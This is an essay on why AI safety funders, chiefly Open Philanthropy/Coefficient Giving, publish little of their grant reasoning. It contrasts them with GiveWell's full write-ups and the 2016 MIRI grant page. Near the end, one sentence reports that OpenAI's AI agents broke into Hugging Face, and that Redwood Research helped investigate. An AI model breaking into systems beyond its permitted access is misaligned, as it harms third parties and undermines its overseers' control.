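# Why AI safety funders publish little of their grant evaluations

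## The funders, and how much a funder can disclose

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Outside the AI companies, philanthropy pays for much of it. A small number of foundations, pooled funds and donor advisers support research nonprofits, training programmes, policy groups and individual researchers. Before a funder makes a grant, someone there usually writes a grant evaluation, an internal assessment of whether the organisation or person should get the money, including any doubts. The funder may then publish its reasons in a write-up, which can be anything from one sentence to many pages, but in AI safety is usually closer to one sentence.

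Two grants from 2025 illustrate the gap. In August GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommended $9.6 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for a campaign to distribute insecticide-treated nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell published a page explaining that malaria is common in Ituri, that few people there would have nets without the campaign, and that its staff estimated the money would do 16 times as much good per dollar as their benchmark. In September Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (renamed Coefficient Giving that November), recommended about three times as much, $28,675,000 over three years, to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. The public text, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, is three sentences long. In it, Open Philanthropy said that the money would expand the technical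 research team and pay for a governance team, that FAR.AI works on making AI systems trustworthy, and that it had also supported FAR.AI in April. It did not explain why it chose FAR.AI over other groups, what worried the investigator, or what would count as failure.

The donors are largely the same people, so they probably don't explain the difference in disclosure. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant ever, $276 million for more nets in the same country. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it contributed $212 million of this with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who are also Coefficient Giving's main source of funds.

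### Whose money, and who reads the reasons

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. It researches global health charities and directs gifts from the public and large sums from Coefficient Giving. Its readers are donors who have to decide whether to trust a recommendation, often with no other source of advice.

Tuna and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, started Good Ventures in 2011. Its partnership with GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and is now called Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) says that for most of the time since then, its employees worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Other donors now matter more than they used to, and gave over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 up to November (Coefficient Giving, 2025).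 Staff have to convince senior colleagues and a small group of very large donors, who can ask for the reasoning directly.

What the public can learn about AI safety funding depends largely on what Coefficient Giving publishes. Since 2014 it has directed over $8 billion across all its causes, in more than 6,000 grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, counts 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million. The estimates for all the other funders in the same table add up to roughly $154 million, with some double counting.

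Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, accounts for over $60 million of that remainder. It designs giving strategies for wealthy clients and recommends grants for them to make, so those clients are the main audience for its reasoning. It also runs some funds of its own.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 89 grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded it since 2019. It allocates money through the S-process, in which several evaluators state their priorities and an algorithm combines these into grants. The reasoning circulates mainly among the evaluators and the funder.

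Two smaller funders have dealt more directly with the public. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. It pooled donations, many from individuals, and made grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000 to researchers and new projects. Its parent body closed it in 2026 and opened a successor, as EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* explains. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is a website where applicants post proposals publicly and anyone can read the discussion. Donors can fund proposals directly, and so can "regrantors", individuals with a budget to give away on their own judgement. About $6 million passed through the site in 2025.

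Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a share of their income, typically a tenth, to effective charities, and it passes donations on to charities and funds. It also examines the evaluators and funds that its donors rely on. Its readers are ordinary donors choosing between funds.

### What a grant evaluation contains

The most detailed public account of an evaluation at the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, comes from Helen Toner, who ran its grants process in its early years. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner writes that an investigator starts by asking why to make the grant, how it fits the needs of the field, what the money would pay for, and what the grantee could do with more or less of it. The investigator also asks who else might fund the work, what the funder hopes will happen, and what could go wrong. Another basic question is how the grantee feels about publicity, so disclosure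 comes up before anyone has decided on the grant.

These questions rest on a theory of impact, an account of how the money is supposed to lead to the result. For a net campaign, the chain is short and other people have measured most of its steps. An AI safety group might run a training programme that produces a handful of researchers, who develop a technique that a company adopts years later. The investigator also looks at the budget and at what the applicant has done so far, and may ask referees who know the applicant's work. But Toner said that Open Philanthropy did not require a strong track record or a demonstrable evidence base. It could fund a person who seemed especially competent and had a reasonable idea but too little money.

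Funders compare each possible grant with other uses of the money. According to Open Philanthropy's *Questions We Ask Ourselves Making Grant*, staff consider comparative advantage by asking who else could fund the work and why they aren't doing so. Funders also rank candidate grants against each other, but by different methods. GiveWell generally ranks grants by estimated cost-effectiveness, and its staff return to the estimate at every stage. Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less useful for causes whose final goal is very hard to measure, such as lowering the chance of a global catastrophe. For those causes it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and "stack ranking", which means putting the options in order from best to worst. A GiveWell page can therefore be built around a number that outsiders can check. An equally full page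 on an AI safety grant would have to reveal how named groups ranked against one another and what the investigator thought of the people who run them.

Under Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator typically writes a short case to get agreement that a grant is worth pursuing, spends one to three months investigating it, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, and then submits a longer write-up to managers and leadership. The files vary in completeness. A rule that Toner described in 2017 required senior staff to understand and support the case for at least 50% of each programme officer's grantmaking. Up to 40% could go to grants that they could imagine supporting if they knew more, and up to 10% to "discretionary" grants that met neither condition. Coefficient Giving still allows discretionary grants without the standard approval. Publishing every file would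 therefore not give outsiders a complete case for every grant, since some were made mainly on trust in the programme officer.

### The degrees of disclosure

A funder has many options between publishing nothing about a grant evaluation and publishing the whole file. The table lists them from least to most disclosure, and where each is used as of late 2026.

| Degree of disclosure | What an outsider learns | Where it occurs |
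|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only what the recipient chooses to announce | Coefficient Giving's safety and privacy exceptions; probably many grants by Longview's clients |
| Legal filing | Payer, recipient, sum and a few words of purpose, often a year or more late | US foundations and charities that pay grants |
| Recipient and amount | Who received how much, usually within months | Coefficient Giving's fund databases |
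| A sentence on purpose | What the money is for | Good Ventures; Survival and Flourishing Fund; the Long-Term Future Fund's database |
| A paragraph of reasons | Why the funder chose this recipient | Many Manifund grants; the Long-Term Future Fund's older payout reports |
| Full evaluation | The case, the estimates and the reservations | GiveWell |
| Rejections and later results | What the funder turned down, and how past grants turned out | GiveWell for selected results; Manifund for proposals that drew no money |

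A single grant can be disclosed at two levels of detail. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $22 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Good Ventures' entry, *Against Malaria Foundation — Insecticide-Treated Bednets*, lists only the organisation, the date, the amount, a line on purpose and a note that GiveWell had recommended the grant. Readers have to go to GiveWell for the reasons. AI safety grants from the same donors seldom have a second organisation that publishes the reasons for them.

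### What the law requires

Most US organisations with federal tax exemption must file Form 990 every year, and the public can read the filings, according to ProPublica, which hosts copies. Private foundations file a variant, Form 990-PF, which lists each grant's recipient, amount and purpose. Public charities list on Schedule I of the ordinary form each domestic organisation that received more than $5,000 from them in the year. For grants to individuals in the US, they report the number of recipients and the total by type of assistance, without names. OpenGrants' *What has this foundation actually funded?* (2026), an unofficial index of both forms, held 15.3 million grant records from 196,588 funders in September 2026. The purpose given is often a phrase like "general support", and neither form has a field for the funder's reasons for making a grant.

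Donor-advised funds reveal less about who chose a grant. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives money to the charity and then advises on where it should go. The charity lists the resulting grants on its own return but does not have to link any of them to an account or an adviser. A limited liability company without tax-exempt status does not file a Form 990, and no general rule requires it to list its gifts.

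Coefficient Giving uses several of these forms together. The company that employs most of its staff generally pays no grants itself. It recommends them to an affiliated grantmaking body, to the Good Ventures Foundation, or to outside charities such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. Coefficient Giving has donor-advised funds at these charities, according to its *Public Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. There are ordinary legal and tax reasons for this structure, but it makes the AI safety portfolio harder to reconstruct from tax filings. Anyone trying to do so must search the returns of several bodies, and cannot distinguish Coefficient Giving's recommendations from those of thousands of other advisers in the two big charities' returns.

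UK charities that prepare full accruals accounts follow an accounting standard called the Charities SORP. If grantmaking is a material part of its work, a charity must name the institutions that received material grants and give the amounts, in its accounts or on its website. It does not have to name individual recipients, and trustees may withhold an institution's name if disclosure would seriously prejudice the work of the charity or the recipient. UK rules, like US rules, let funders decide whether to publish their reasons for a grant.

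### Where the funders stand in late 2026

Coefficient Giving's disclosure policy is hard to determine because its own statements differ. According to its FAQ for grantees, the website carries basic information on all grants by default, including a broad account of the rationale. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* describes a narrower policy. Each fund's database covers the "vast majority" of its grants, with rare exceptions where publicity could endanger a grantee or make the work much less effective, and the organisation wrote summary pages for most grants only from 2012 to mid-2025. The FAQ may be out of date. The three sentences on FAR.AI must be from one of the last summary pages. These summaries were already limited, because in 2016 Open Philanthropy had stopped writing about every grant in detail, but employees still drafted them to describe the grant "and why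 we made it", under the procedure in Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*.

It is also unclear how much money the databases leave out. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), an outsider's attempt to add up grants across funders, suggested that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of the funder's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI. The analyst accepted the point and raised the totals to allow for grants not yet published and grants that never would be. This doesn't necessarily contradict the policy's "vast majority", because that phrase refers to the number of grants over a fund's whole history, while the comment was about dollars in a single year. Entries also normally appear some months after the grant. But a few large unpublished grants could change the totals a lot, and the *AI Safety Funder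 Bulletin* could not find a total for them either.

Funders publish even less about the grants they turn down. Coefficient Giving funds over 99.5% of the grants that reach conditional approval, so nearly all of its selection happens earlier, in conversations and short internal write-ups that outsiders never see.

After each round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of its recommendations, with recipients, sums and a few words on purpose. The *Bulletin* estimates Longview's total but leaves its number of grants blank, which fits a body that reports to clients. Manifund is the most open of the AI safety funders. Its regrantors often post their reasons beside a proposal, and unfunded proposals stay on the site. Some results are public too. *Regranting in 2026* reports that Joel Becker and Evan Hubinger gave $38,000 to ChinaTalk, then a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000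 a year, and that it now has five full-time staff. This is useful, though staff growth is weak evidence of impact. Manifund's sums are also small, around 1% of the total in the *Bulletin*'s table.

GiveWell discloses the most. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns*, its page on a $96 million grant for mosquito nets, records the staff's views as of the decision in December 2024 and leaves out everything they learned later, including the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid. The prediction can therefore be checked against the outcome, and GiveWell now publishes "lookbacks" that do this for some completed grants. The lookback on earlier net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo drew on several independent data sources and on interviews that GiveWell paid for. Even GiveWell publishes late, however. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in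 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), the summary of the $276 million grant, appeared in August 2026, three months after approval, with a note that the in-depth report was still to come.

In *Suggestions for Individual Donors from Coefficient Giving*, one of the funder's own staff recommends GiveWell to small donors partly because its "exhaustive public writeups" do much to assure them that their money will be well spent.

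## How GiveWell published its reasoning, and why Open Philanthropy stopped

GiveWell can publish full pages partly because of the charities it chooses. To join its "top charities", a short list for donors who want high confidence, an organisation must run a programme backed by strong academic evidence, such as distributing mosquito nets. GiveWell's *Process for Identifying Top Charities* explains that staff look for this evidence in published studies because they have never found evidence as rigorous in a charity's evaluation of its own work. So the evidence for the hardest part of the case, that nets reduce malaria, is public before GiveWell starts. Its staff still have to find out whether the charity runs the programme well, what the results cost, and what it would do with more money.

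GiveWell's *Our Criteria for Top Charities* (2020) also required charities to accept public discussion of their record, "both the good and the bad". Its *What does it mean when a charity declines to participate* (2017) counted 23 organisations that GiveWell had invited to apply. Ten became top charities or second-tier "standout" charities, and nine of the other thirteen declined to take part. When a charity withdraws, GiveWell typically publishes a page recording this, along with any documents it has permission to release.

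GiveWell's criteria aim partly at impact and partly at recommendations that other people can easily trust. GiveWell admits that there may be many better giving opportunities that fail the criteria or that it doesn't know about. This matters for any comparison with AI safety, because GiveWell looked for grants it could explain to the public and never found a way to explain every kind of grant.

### From investigation to published page

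GiveWell staff investigate a charity by interviewing it, reading its budgets and internal reports, often talking to its other funders, and usually visiting at least once to see the work. They put as much of this material online as they can, including interview notes, photographs and the charity's own documents, and cite it in their finished page on the charity.

Karnofsky described the later steps in a September 2014 post that Coefficient Giving now publishes as *Challenges of Transparency*. It first ran on GiveWell's blog, when Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy later added a note that "we" in the post could mean either organisation.

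Drafting was slow, mainly because grant decisions depend so much on judgement. Karnofsky wrote that even the most straightforward-looking decisions involve a lot of guesswork. GiveWell published both its evidence and its guesses and marked which was which, so phrases like "we would guess that" are common on its pages. Since 2023, its grant pages have also summarised the key assumptions, the cost-effectiveness and the largest sources of uncertainty, according to GiveWell's *Our Approach to Transparency*.

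The draft then went to a "vet", a staff member who had not helped write the page and who checked that each statement had appropriate support. By 2014 GiveWell did this for most public pages, but generally not for blog posts, which it treated as more informal. The charity also saw the draft, and agreeing on the wording could take weeks or months.

GiveWell relies heavily on footnotes to show the evidence for what it publishes. It tells readers they can assume that a factual statement without a link or footnote has no further support. A blog post gives the broad argument and links to a more detailed page, whose footnotes lead to the documents. A reader who doubts one number can trace it to its source without reading anything else, which is what Karnofsky meant by spot-checking.

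GiveWell keeps the old version online when it substantially revises a review. It publishes a blog post every quarter for questions and criticism. In 2022 it also held a contest, Change Our Mind, in which it asked outsiders to find fault with its cost-effectiveness analyses. It also publishes short notes on programmes it looked at briefly and set aside.

GiveWell has sometimes fallen behind in publishing its research. In an account of its own shortcomings, it called a backlog of unpublished work "a substantial failure to be transparent", although it doubted that publishing the work would have changed any recommendation. Even though GiveWell existed to provide this kind of disclosure, it found it hard to publish enough for outsiders to understand and criticise the reasoning behind every decision.

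### What GiveWell gained, and what it risked

Karnofsky thought in 2014 that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and he put the effect on GiveWell's own thinking first. Staff found mistakes while drafting and discussing the text with charities, and he counted much of the writing time as checking rather than publicity. In its account of its research backlog, GiveWell says that writing up research and asking for feedback had "on occasion" changed its conclusions, which partly supports him. Both statements come from GiveWell itself, and neither includes a number.

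He also argued that publishing its reasoning made GiveWell credible. He doubted that any reader checked most of its claims, but some checked many or a few, and others relied on those who had. This works only if readers can choose which claims to check, so GiveWell could not know in advance which claims had to be right.

If readers found badly researched or badly worded claims, they would have to check everything from then on or trust GiveWell less, and Karnofsky expected most busy people to trust it less. He noticed that GiveWell was reluctant to publish thoughts it had not yet worked out, because readers counted on its pages to be thorough, reliable and clear. Another funder had told him that it kept its reasoning private because the reasoning fell short of academic standards and would not look credible.

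The last benefit was to other donors. Someone new to large-scale giving could find very little written about how to do it, and Karnofsky hoped that if GiveWell published its work, other foundations might eventually do the same. He didn't claim that every foundation should publish, and he wrote that GiveWell would seriously consider dropping its emphasis on transparency if it came to believe it could do more good that way.

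### The 2016 page on MIRI

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell Labs, a project inside GiveWell to look for giving opportunities outside its usual criteria. GiveWell initially planned to publish the full details of the project's deeper investigations, except for confidential material, as it already did for charities. Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote in depth about most of its grants. It skipped some write-ups to save staff time or because a grantee was uncomfortable with what Open Philanthropy would have written, and it wanted to be able to skip them without the omission looking strange.

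The fullest example from AI safety is a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was then working mostly on mathematical questions about how an advanced AI system could reason reliably. Good Ventures, which paid the grant, records it as $500,000 awarded in August 2016 (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September as the largest it had ever received.

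Open Philanthropy published a long page about the decision because many people, including its own staff, struggled to judge MIRI, and other donors would want a candid opinion. MIRI had submitted five recent results that it considered among its best. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer employees, to see what one more hire might contribute. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic) split four of the papers so that two advisers read each one. Open Philanthropy also sought reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

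The fifth result was on "logical induction", a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it private, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's programme and why it might matter. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare views. Open Philanthropy posted the academics' reviews of the three published papers online without names, and three of the four advisers allowed it to do the same with theirs.

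Open Philanthropy's verdict was mostly unfavourable. It thought MIRI had made only modest progress on its main research programme. It also thought, tentatively, that the programme was a less promising way to reduce the danger from AI than other work it could support. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, produced very powerful AI within twenty years. They thought the submitted work, taken together, was about what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

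Open Philanthropy also wrote that MIRI's odd and tactless communication had often put mainstream researchers off the problem, and that its staff had sometimes behaved unprofessionally. It added that MIRI had little contact with universities and almost nobody with practical experience of machine learning.

Open Philanthropy recommended the grant anyway. It thought its own assessment could easily be wrong, since MIRI had worked on the problem for years when hardly anyone else did. It gave MIRI credit for early writing on value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, and for bringing new researchers into the field. It also wanted to compensate MIRI for the many hours its senior people had spent on the review.

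The explanation of the grant's size is perhaps the most informative part of the page. Staff thought they could defend any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million, and they picked one that would signal real but limited support. A grants database would show the same $500,000 whether staff doubted the group's research or admired the group but thought it needed no more money.

The page still fell short of GiveWell's standard. Open Philanthropy gave its conclusions about the research programme but left out most of the argument behind them, which it promised to add later. Readers could see that the advisers doubted the work's relevance, and could read the reviews of three papers, but they couldn't see the reasoning that connected the two.

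Open Philanthropy explained its renewed support for MIRI much more briefly than its first grant. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* covers a renewal of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount, in a few paragraphs. The main reason for the increase was one very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy described as outstanding and interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy said it was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. It had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an excessive endorsement of MIRI.

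A reader of both pages could see that Open Philanthropy had changed its mind for roughly the kind of reason it had said might do so, and could fairly ask whether one enthusiastic reviewer was enough. In 2019, it recommended another $2,652,500 over two years and referred readers to its earlier write-ups for the basic pros and cons.

MIRI wasn't the only AI safety group whose grant Open Philanthropy explained publicly. *Future of Life Institute General Support* gives the staff's rationale for a grant of just $100,000 to the institute, which works on global catastrophic risks, and says that they had reservations about the institute's plans.

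### The case for writing less

Ten days after MIRI's announcement, Karnofsky (2016) reported in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. He said that people, including those at Open Philanthropy, had confused the idea that philanthropists should share what they learn with the idea that they should explain every decision fully enough for outsiders to understand and criticise it. He still believed the first, but now thought the second was right for GiveWell and wrong for Open Philanthropy.

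He argued first that the two organizations had different audiences. GiveWell exists mainly to make recommendations to the public, and it offers its openness as a key reason to follow them. Open Philanthropy's task was to give money away as well as it could. In 2016 it worked mainly for one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz, so it didn't need to persuade the public before making grants.

Open Philanthropy's reasoning was also becoming harder to write down. GiveWell looks for grants it can justify with information anyone can obtain and verify. Open Philanthropy had dropped that condition so it could take risks on a wider range of projects. It had hired specialists and come to rely on outside experts, including technical advisers on AI, whose views rested on deep knowledge that was hard to convey on a public page. Karnofsky gave the example of two blog posts he wrote to explain the case for AI safety.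 They took a great deal of his time, and he thought they conveyed only a broad outline, well short of the justification GiveWell gives for a top charity.

According to Karnofsky, few general readers had useful criticisms to offer because they never saw the full case, so Open Philanthropy got most of its criticism from people who already knew the field. The 2016 argument also included concerns about reputation and about opponents who might exploit what they read. In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, published in February 2017, Karnofsky credited "insiders" with much valuable feedback and warned that careless public discussion could do more harm than good.

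Open Philanthropy also had an administrative reason for stopping. Programme officers used to write a single document to recommend a grant internally and explain it to the public. Open Philanthropy had since assigned the public text to other employees. This made the process more efficient and gave programme officers more time for their main work, but writing the public text became an additional task that no longer helped anyone decide whether to make a grant.

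Karnofsky thought most of the value of openness lay in sharing the "big picture" of how Open Philanthropy thought. Outsiders could learn this from its pages on each cause, its annual reviews and its posts about major changes of mind, without an explanation of every grant. He still planned detailed write-ups for many grants, particularly representative or interesting ones. Most others would get a database entry with the date, amount, recipient and a link to the relevant cause. He called the immediate changes "relatively minor", and expected Open Philanthropy to remain much more open than other funders.

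### How far that argument reaches

Karnofsky was right that GiveWell's standard doesn't automatically apply to a funder with one main source of money. If Tuna and Moskovitz were satisfied, a complete public case would not have moved any more of their money. But that argument removes only one of the benefits he had listed in 2014, credibility with donors. He had also valued public write-ups because other philanthropists could learn from them, and in 2016 he still wanted Open Philanthropy to help others learn from its work.

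The argument from complexity is weaker than it looks, because a public page can be useful without containing everything an expert knows. The 2017 renewal for MIRI is a good test, since it relied on the kind of evidence Karnofsky had in mind, the private opinion of a respected specialist. Open Philanthropy didn't name the reviewer, but it could still tell readers that the review had been decisive, why it valued the reviewer's opinion, and that its own advisers leaned the other way. Outsiders could then see how much the decision depended on a review they couldn't verify.

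The lack of useful criticism is harder to interpret. Readers can't find flaws in reasoning they haven't seen, and Karnofsky's main example was a pair of posts that, by his own description, left out most of the reasoning. He may also have counted some of the benefit of publishing as private feedback from insiders, such as when an expert read a public page and then emailed him about it.

However, Karnofsky had helped run GiveWell for years while it published far more of its reasoning, and he wrote in 2017 that a long effort at public discussion had still brought very little useful feedback of this kind. So publishing too little can't be the whole explanation for the lack of feedback. But that experience mostly covers one format, long research pages with room for comments. GiveWell apparently still thought outsiders had something to offer, since it held a contest for critics in 2022.

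Open Philanthropy partly created the extra work of writing a separate public text by dividing the writing between two groups of staff. The division may have been sensible, since programme officers are scarce and an internal memo can be blunter than a public page. It also meant that clearer thinking, the first benefit named in 2014, came from writing the internal document. But it put at risk correction by grantees, who saw a draft of the reasons, and by readers, who saw the final version.

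Outsiders can learn from a funder's big-picture reasoning why it supports AI safety research, and perhaps which approaches it likes, but not why it funded one group over another. That mattered less in 2016, when Open Philanthropy had made few AI grants. With more than 200 public AI safety grants a year, much of the quality of grantmaking depends on how funders choose between applicants.

By 2021 Open Philanthropy could publish less about a large AI safety grant than Karnofsky's argument required. That year it recommended $9.42 million, in four grants, to Redwood Research, a new organisation working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. The official text, in Longterm Wiki's copy, gives little beyond the amount, the fact that Redwood was new, its general aim and the cause it belonged to. It includes no reasons for choosing Redwood and no reservations,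 although the sum was almost nineteen times the 2016 grant to MIRI and Redwood had hardly any record for outsiders to examine. A large grant to a new research group seems like exactly the sort that Karnofsky had said he would explain, though one case can't establish how many detailed write-ups Open Philanthropy produced after 2016.

### From one database to many funds

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, its director of communications explained the new name in a post on its website. According to the post, the old name had signalled in 2014 that the organisation would consider many causes and was unusually transparent. In its early days, it had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and written openly about the possible downsides of new hires. But as the organisation grew, the director wrote, "that kind of radical transparency didn't scale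 well". Openness remained one of its four operating values, but was no longer "the centerpiece of our identity".

The claim about scale is plausible for the examples in the post, since a funder can manage notes from a few dozen conversations but would need a department to handle notes from thousands. It explains less about grant write-ups, which the post does not mention in that passage. Describing one grant does not obviously take more work when a funder makes more of them, and a larger funder also has more staff. Some of the work may grow faster than the number of grants, for instance if every page needs attention from the same few senior people, but Coefficient Giving did not make that argument. GiveWell also grew, and it wrote in a September 2023 update that it had taken several steps since 2016 to publish more of its research.

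Coefficient Giving changed its name for other reasons too, including its work with a growing number of donors. It turned its internal programmes into funds that outside donors can join. Each fund has a page that outlines its work and names the contributors who agree to be named. According to the announcement, each also has "its own set of featured grants, rather than sharing one centralized database".

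"Featured" suggests a selection, and Coefficient Giving's privacy policy says only that the databases contain "many grants". Its publishing policy, which promises the vast majority, is the most specific of these statements and probably the best guide. According to that policy, the entries are hard to count because Coefficient Giving groups some similar grants into one entry, sometimes waits for a grantee to make its own announcement, and may include contracts for work such as commissioned research. Longterm Wiki lists 2,625 grants by Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than 6,000 since 2014. Grouping probably accounts for some of the difference, and the wiki may be incomplete, so the difference is not a reliable count of unpublished grants.

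The old summary pages are still online, so readers can learn why Open Philanthropy hesitated over MIRI ten years ago. But the database entry for a grant made in 2026 gives little more than the recipient and the amount.

### A $160 million grant in 2026

Resolution, formerly called Sequent, is a new organisation that wants to do rigorous alignment research at something like the pace of the AI companies, with AI systems doing part of the theoretical work. Resolution reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the grant consists of a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. The total is 320 times what MIRI received in 2016. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a comparable account.

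| | MIRI, 2016 | Resolution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $500,000 for one year | $108 million, plus $52 million on conditions |
| Author of the main public account | Open Philanthropy | Resolution |
| How the funder examined the work | Advisers and academics reviewed MIRI's papers | No public account; six weeks from first conversation to confirmation |
| The funder's doubts | Research programme, conduct, distance from universities | No public account |
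| Reason for the size | To signal real but limited support | No public account, though part depends on hiring and computing needs |

Resolution's announcement gives its own reasons for doing the work. It argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that nonprofits have far less capital than the companies whose products they study. The announcement is also meant to recruit theorists, engineers and operations staff, so readers wouldn't expect it to include the funder's worries about Resolution. The condition on the $52 million may reflect one such worry, that the organisation might not grow fast enough to use the money, but staged payment could equally be ordinary prudence.

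Resolution presents the six weeks as a sign of how quickly Coefficient Giving can now move. Outsiders can't tell whether that speed was justified. It may have been, since staff could have known the founders' work for years, and if AI is advancing as fast as Resolution believes, a slow decision has drawbacks too. Coefficient Giving could explain in a short page who reviewed the research plan and what would lead it to stop paying. Open Philanthropy answered both kinds of question for MIRI.

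People other than donors also have an interest in such answers. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone deciding how far to trust that investigation might reasonably want to know what Coefficient Giving thinks of Redwood's work.

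### Many donors instead of one couple

The 2016 argument about audience depended on where the money came from, and the sources of funding are changing. The first new donors probably did little to weaken the argument, because large donors can ask for a briefing, just as Tuna and Moskovitz can. Coefficient Giving's Lead Exposure Action Fund, for example, raised over $125 million from a dozen partners to reduce lead poisoning.

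The next group of donors may be different. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since gone public at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. It also reports that many employees will become millionaires, though many can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

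An employee with a few million dollars to give is more like GiveWell's readers than like Tuna and Moskovitz, because he or she has to choose between funds and may not be able to talk privately with the people who run them. Many of these donors also understand AI well, which weakens Karnofsky's other argument, that general readers seldom had useful criticism to offer.

Still, some donors who join a fund may not ask for reasons for each grant, because they trust its managers and look only at its strategy. Coefficient Giving seems to have had such readers in mind when it redesigned its website in 2025 to be clearer to newcomers. Potential hires, journalists and grantees had told it that they couldn't easily work out what it did. Longer grant pages would not have solved that problem, but GiveWell's layered pages serve both readers who want only a summary and those who want the details. A donor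 who wants to spot-check Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants before joining a fund can try the old summary pages, but will usually have to ask about grants made after mid-2025.

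## What a public write-up costs in staff time

A public write-up takes more work than answering one donor's question about a grant. An investigator can answer the donor in a phone call and leave out whatever seems too delicate. For a public write-up, someone has to turn private notes into prose that a stranger can follow, check the facts, clear the text with the grantee and sometimes with lawyers, and answer readers who write back.

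Drafting can be quick if the notes are good. In early 2022 Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended $200,000 for the founders of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. For the public report he used notes dated March 2022, which gave his two main reasons, and added a few lines in June 2023 saying he had "grown more confused" about the grant's value. The write-up probably took him little time, but it would have taken much longer if he had never written his reasons down.

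Even short write-ups can contain mistakes that staff must correct. When Oliver Habryka, another manager, published brief reasons for 15 of the fund's grants, a reader noticed that one grantee had the description of someone else's project and that another grant was listed with two different amounts. The wrong description had to be corrected both on the forum and on the fund's own site. Another reader asked why the fund supported so few medium-sized organisations, and Habryka replied with several paragraphs on how the fund fitted in among larger funders. Donors may have learned more about the fund's strategy from his answer than from any single write-up, but writing it was extra work.

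GiveWell found that clearing a text with its charities can take weeks or months, though staff presumably spend most of that time on other work. The Long-Term Future Fund also had to satisfy the charity that housed it. For a 2023 report, the charity's lawyers asked the fund to highlight its eligibility criteria, and parts of the appendix were a compromise between the fund and others at the charity.

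### Seventy hours for two posts

Karnofsky gave one of the few published figures for this kind of work. He was one of the organisation's most senior people, and he spent more than 70 hours, or nearly two weeks of full-time work, writing and revising his two posts on the case for AI safety in 2016. Many other people also spent time on them.

The 70 hours spent on the posts are a poor guide to how long a grant write-up takes, because the posts made the case for a whole field. Anyone explaining a later AI grant could link to them. Spread over the 226 public AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025 alone, 70 hours comes to less than 20 minutes per grant. Someone writing up a single grant can assume the field matters and explain only why this group should get this much money.

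Open Philanthropy freed programme officers' time by giving the public text to separate staff, but it could then no longer use one document both internally and publicly. The new writer first had to learn what the officer already knew. The officer was still involved, since many of the public pages carried a note that the grant investigator had reviewed the text but not written it.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund's reports shrank

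For most of its history, the Long-Term Future Fund had no separate writers, so the managers who chose the grants also wrote up the reasons. They were mainly researchers and organisers with other jobs. According to Asya Bergal, who became the fund's chair in 2021, they generally worked on it for three to ten hours a week.

Habryka wrote long evaluations for the April 2019 round and later described his write-ups from that period as "quite rough". Zhang recalled that when a funding cycle had only 27 grants, the managers could give fairly detailed reasoning for each.

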